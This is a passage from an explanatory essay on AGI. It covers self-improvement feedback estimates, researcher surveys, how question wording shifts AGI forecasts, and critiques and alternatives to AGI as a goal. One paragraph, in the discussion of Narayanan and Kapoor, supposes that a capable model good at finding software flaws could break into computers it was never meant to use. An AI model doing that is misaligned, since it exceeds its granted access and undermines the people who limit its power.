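The product is therefore greater than 1 only if each extra ECI point raises the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. Based on company reports and surveys about engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. With a product below 1, progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding people and chips. The researchers conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

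They call this calculation rough, and its conclusion is easy to reverse. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year when all stages of training are included. That figure would put the return to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. The companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and coding agents.

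The speed of progress doesn't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number", like the one for epidemics, which is above 1 when improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. In its model, the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. According to METR, AI research could speed up substantially before AI has fully automated it.

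Even self-sustaining progress might not lead to general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI could keep finding better ways to train models that optimise code, while those models got little better at nursing because there was no good data on nursing to learn from. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues accept that narrow progress may eventually spread to other kinds of work, but experiments on mathematics and programming have only partly answered whether skills transfer in this way.

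A defender of this route can reply that today's methods only have to produce an AI researcher good enough to invent better methods, perhaps including one for learning that lasts, rather than general intelligence itself. The reply is strong because human researchers hope to do the same thing, and nobody considers that a fallacy. But inventing a new method depends on judging which ideas are worth testing, and METR's November results suggest that models are still weak at this. Brockman expected people to stay closely involved in managing OpenAI's automated researcher. He told Kantrowitz that a junior researcher left alone for too long will probably go down a path that isn't very useful.

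### What AI researchers think

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey on this question in March 2025. Most of the 475 respondents worked at universities. Of those who answered, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

This shows that the large companies' optimism was not typical of the field at the time, but it is weaker evidence about today's methods than it looks. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and they answered well before Astra. The wording is also ambiguous, because "scaling up" could mean only building larger models with more data, or it could include the longer reasoning, reinforcement learning, tools and notes that have produced much of the progress since. Someone who took the narrower meaning could have answered "very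 unlikely" and still expected AGI soon from a language model with a few additions.

The better-known surveys since then have mostly asked when AGI will arrive, so they don't show how many researchers have changed their minds about the methods. A new survey would be more useful if it asked about specific abilities, such as whether written notes can make up for fixed weights.

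## Does the choice of definition matter, and is AGI a good goal?

Surveys about when AGI will arrive give dates decades apart, partly because they ask about different things. One example comes from a single survey of 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

Survey researchers asked one random group when there would be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another group about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

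These answers are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. The instructions for both questions were to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to exclude cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. The full automation group also first had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as surgery, may make "every occupation" seem much harder to automate than "every task".

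The 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found this gap. Researchers put HLMI at about 2061 and full automation at about 2138, 122 years after the survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* points out that people mostly quote the HLMI date, and combines the answers to both questions into one estimate to avoid this. A journalist who quoted only the full automation date could have reported that AI researchers thought human-level AI was more than a century away.

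Even specialists lose track of the wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, write that full automation requires economic deployment, although the question told people to ignore adoption. They also describe HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is an older and much easier standard, from a survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, whose respondents gave it an even chance by about 2040–2050. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, which the researchers then checked.)

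### Other forecasts and what they ask

Three newer sets of forecasts show how much the targets vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Metaculus, a website, combines forecasts from anyone who takes part. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he moved his forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028.

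| Target | What AI must do | Who answered | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of labour | Be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2116 |
| HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2047 |
| AGI | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
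| "First general AI system" | Pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and score high on tests of knowledge and programming | About 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| "Weakly general AI" | Pass an easier Turing test, a test of common sense and the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn one difficult Atari game | About 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
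| Automated coder | Be so good that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 |

The easier targets have earlier dates. The automated coder is a narrow milestone, since a company could reach it without an AI that can do other kinds of work, such as running a school. Metaculus needs questions with a definite answer, so it defines general AI by a short list of tests. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes its dates earlier, because a short list is easier to satisfy than a broad idea of AGI.

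The Forecasting Research Institute's date is also easy to misread. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, assuming it does happen by then, gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Someone who held both views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Under the same assumption, the median date for a 75% chance was 2065. Interpolating between the two dates puts an even chance overall at about 2057.

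The panelists were forecasting whether more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which can differ from forecasting whether it will exist. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the same panel, needed a correction after a critic noticed a similar problem. The average expert had estimated that 23% of panelists would say AI progress by 2030 had been "rapid", and the institute had presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who was sure progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

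### Is it the wording or the people?

Comparing Metaculus's forecast of 2032 with the experts' forecast of 2050 can't show how much the wording matters, because different people answered. Cases where only the wording changed are better evidence.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Gap between the middle dates |
|---|---|---|
| Every occupation instead of every task (Grace and colleagues) | Pool of researchers and year | 69 years |
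| AGI instead of eight-hour programming tasks (Forecasting Research Institute) | Panel of experts and year | 20 years |
| Giving the chance by a certain year instead of the year for a certain chance (Grace and colleagues) | Definition of HLMI, pool of researchers and year | 17 years |
| 2022 survey instead of 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Definition of HLMI | 13 years |
| Undergraduate degree from outside Asia instead of from Asia (Grace and colleagues) | Definition of HLMI and year | 11 years |
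| Experts instead of superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Definition of AGI and year | 3 years |

The 20-year gap in the second row is hardly surprising, because doing a day's programming with 80% reliability is much easier than outperforming most professionals in every office job. The 17-year gap is more worrying, because everyone in that comparison had the same definition of HLMI. Some gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 or 50 years, and others gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% or 90%. Answers in the first format put HLMI 34 years away and answers in the second put it 17 years away, so many researchers evidently had no firm date in mind.

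In these surveys, the answers depended more on which question was asked than on which experts answered it. Experts might still disagree even if they used the same definition. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who look at the same data reach very different conclusions. The 11-year difference between researchers educated in Asia and those educated elsewhere is also considerable.

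The definition matters because people act on predicted dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in wargames held in 2024 recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues also separate three events a forecast might refer to: a capable system existing in a laboratory, people widely using it, and the economy changing as a result. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Someone defending a power station against hackers needs the earlier date, while someone planning university courses may need the later one.

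### The case against AGI as a goal

If AGI means so many things, perhaps researchers should stop aiming for it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors make the broadest version of this case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps" that already affect AI research and that, they argue, talk of AGI makes worse:

- The "illusion of consensus" is the false impression that people who use the same word share a goal.
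- "Supercharging bad science" means relying on concepts so vague that it is unclear what result would prove a claim wrong.
- "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice as purely technical when it depends on political or ethical views, such as which abilities are worth having.
- The "goal lottery" is the adoption of goals because of luck or money instead of merit, such as the race for top scores on popular benchmarks.
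- "Generality debt" means using a tool's flexibility as an excuse to put off deciding what it is for.
- "Normalized exclusion" means leaving out people and academic fields that should have a say in the goals.

As an example of bad science, they cite researchers who found that a model could link particular objects to a wider visual scene and took this as evidence of "imagination". The everyday word makes the result sound much more important than it is.

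Generality debt may be the most useful of the six ideas. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a system meant to work anywhere has no such conditions. A company that sells a chatbot for "any task" can leave a hospital to find out whether the chatbot omits allergies when it summarises patients' records. Someone still has to do that testing, and it may be harder after the hospital has bought the chatbot.

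Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting more specific and more varied goals, and involving more people in choosing them. For example, they would divide computing power more evenly among different kinds of research. They acknowledge that better definitions, such as the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed, can avoid some of the traps. But they think the term AGI has too much cultural baggage for better definitions to be enough, and that the wish for one unifying vision conflicts with having many goals.

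Their criticisms are often right, but most of the traps would remain without the word AGI. Companies would still compete for top benchmark scores, and a few of them would still own most of the computers. The paper suggests that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This is closer to what most people want from technology, but it is even vaguer than AGI, and nearly every AI company already claims to do it. On vagueness, the paper argues that there are well-established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of, say, patients. That is true, but such checks work because they test something much more specific than benefit to humanity.

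Mitchell (2024) writes in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an essay in *Science*, that governments and the largest technology companies are making important decisions based on what they think AGI will involve. Yet many AI practitioners, she writes, have very different views of intelligence from people who study it in humans and animals. If the practitioners are wrong about intelligence, a more precise definition of AGI won't help much, because it will still describe the wrong thing.

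### Would anyone notice AGI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object less to AGI as a goal than to the idea that reaching it would be a distinct event. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and it changed world politics almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no threshold at which everyone would recognise AGI, and they expect its economic effects to take decades because businesses would have to redesign products, retrain workers and reorganise.

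They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each.

Some definitions of AGI are based on its effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor say such definitions describe the state of the world, not the machine. For instance, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it experiment on patients, so no laboratory test could determine this in advance.

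Other definitions are about what happens inside the system, such as whether it understands cause and effect. These are hard to check, and machines keep passing behavioural tests without having the inner qualities the tests were meant to detect.

Most definitions are based on performance in tests, which developers can train for without making a system useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently. In September 2026, Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman both said that AGI was here, but a hospital could not decide whether to buy Astra, or a regulator whether to restrict it, from their statements alone. OpenAI did act on a more specific finding. It had classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of risk in cybersecurity, and it limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small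 group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Their argument about safety is less convincing. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to affect. An AI that can design a drug has no power to give it to anyone unless people connect it to a clinic. They therefore think people can keep even a very capable AI under control by limiting its power. But some capabilities help a system gain power. A model that is good at finding flaws in software might get into a computer nobody meant it to use. Limits on power are still worth having, but they need to get stronger as capabilities grow.

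They may also be too confident that change will take decades. Electric motors couldn't help factories adopt them, but Sarma and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own adoption, for example by rewriting a company's old systems. They also point out that companies can deliver software almost instantly over the internet.

### What a vague goal is good for

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has compared AGI to the Bay Area. Someone driving there from New York can head west for days and needs to know its exact borders only when they are about to arrive. Similarly, a researcher in 2015 could work on systems that learn a wider range of tasks without deciding whether AGI has to include robotics.

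This is a good answer to the claim that a goal is useless without a sharp definition, but only while every version of the goal lies in the same direction. Los Angeles is also west of New York, so a driver can put off choosing between it and the original destination for much of the journey, but eventually the roads divide. A company that wants AI to do office work might now concentrate on reliability and memory, while one that wants to pass Nilsson's employment test also needs much better robots. Serious people disagree about whether Astra is AGI, which suggests that the field is close enough to AGI for definitions to matter.

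Definitions matter even sooner when people make binding promises, as the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft showed. Climate policy went through a similar change. In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without saying how much warming was dangerous. That was enough to start negotiations and organise research. In 2015, the same process produced a limit in degrees, which made it possible to tell whether countries were on course.

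A shared aim can also help people prepare for danger. Researchers who expect broadly capable machines can study how to supervise them before anyone knows exactly how they will work. Sarma and colleagues compare this with the work of military planners, who prepare for a plausible and very harmful event without first agreeing on how likely it is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that strong agreement on one goal may be essential for collective action on something like the climate crisis, but they don't think AI research should start from that assumption.

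However, preparation needs specific warning signs. Sarma and colleagues suggest two examples, which are AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. Someone can check for these without deciding whether the system is AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor also want early warnings of AI that improves itself, and note that such AI could arrive well before AGI or long after it.

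### "Powerful AI" and "transformative AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, work alone for days or weeks, and use a computer as a remote employee would. Millions of copies could run at once, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

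Amodei's description is much clearer than "as broad as a person" about what the machine would do and why it would matter. A million fast researchers could achieve far more than one very intelligent machine. But the standard is much higher than in most definitions of AGI, since almost no one is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. It also has many parts, and Amodei doesn't say what to call a system that meets all of them except writing novels. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the description mixes capability with power, because it lists abilities such as proving theorems alongside things that someone has to permit, such as ordering materials and giving people instructions.

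"Transformative AI" is defined entirely by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as economic growth ten times as fast as before. If the world economy normally grows by 3% a year, growth of 30% would cut the time it takes to double from about 23 years to less than three.

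The term "transformative AI" helps explain why AI might matter, and it avoids arguments about whether a machine thinks like a person. It could even apply to a collection of narrow systems, if together they changed the world enough. But it is a bad basis for deciding when to act, because nobody can test whether a new model is transformative. The effects come later and depend on what people do with the model. A government that waited for 30% growth before making any rules would be far too late.

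### LeCun's alternative

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing AGI with a goal that doesn't claim to be general. It repeats co-author Yann LeCun's argument that human intelligence is itself specialised.

They define superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns something new. The definition resembles Chollet's, except that they don't call the ability general and don't want to use human performance as the benchmark.

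SAI has some advantages over AGI. It includes useful abilities that no person has, which a test based on human minds would miss. It also lets developers use separate systems for separate jobs. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. Training a model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them, as Gato's Atari results suggested.

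But SAI is more like AGI than it sounds. A system that could learn to outperform people at any human task would easily satisfy Voss's definition of AGI as the ability to learn anything. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that one large model may send different questions to different specialised parts of itself. Such a model could still be very general from the user's point of view.

The paper's new goal also has some of the faults it finds in others. The paper rejects the definition in OpenAI's Charter because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. But measuring how quickly a system can learn "any task" also requires choosing some tasks to try. The paper limits the tasks beyond human ability to those with "utility" but deliberately leaves that word undefined. "Speed" could also mean several things. Suppose one system learns to diagnose a rare disease in an hour, using 10,000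 chips and a million scans, and another takes a week with one chip and 50 scans. The first takes less time, but a hospital with only 50 scans would need the second.

Goldfeder and colleagues hope that SAI would encourage a greater variety of methods. They worry that too much research depends on language models, and they argue that these models' errors build up as the text gets longer. If each word fragment has a 0.1% chance of going fatally wrong, the chance of producing 1,000 fragments without such an error is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For 10,000 fragments it is about 0.005%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct them. Models that check their work can recover from some mistakes, so the formula overstates the difficulty of long tasks. Funding other approaches is still sensible in case language models reach a limit. Goldfeder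 and colleagues prefer systems that learn a model of the world, which LeCun has advocated for years.

### Is superintelligence the new goal?

"Superintelligence" has become more popular with companies and politicians than any of these terms. Meta created a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and that July Mark Zuckerberg promised a "personal superintelligence" that would know its users well and help them achieve their goals. In November, Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He described AI that would serve people, stay within limits and often specialise in one field, such as medical diagnosis.

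On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company can introduce all of these for the AI it already has without deciding whether that AI is superintelligent.

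Four days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments apparently didn't need a shared name for the subject to arrange talks, but they would need a definition to agree on any limits.

Superintelligence has therefore partly replaced AGI in the names of laboratories and agreements, but not in most attempts to measure or forecast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and ARC Prize all still ask about AGI or general AI, and Brockman welcomed people to the "AGI era". Companies have an obvious commercial reason to use the new word, since executives who say that AGI has arrived need something else to promise investors.

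Whether the goal has changed depends on what people mean by superintelligence. In the strict sense, it would need at least the breadth of AGI, so a company pursuing it has kept the original goal and made it harder. But Suleyman's medical system could be superhuman at diagnosis and unable to do anything else, as AlphaFold is with proteins. By the usual definitions, that would be narrow AI, and a company could build it without building AGI.
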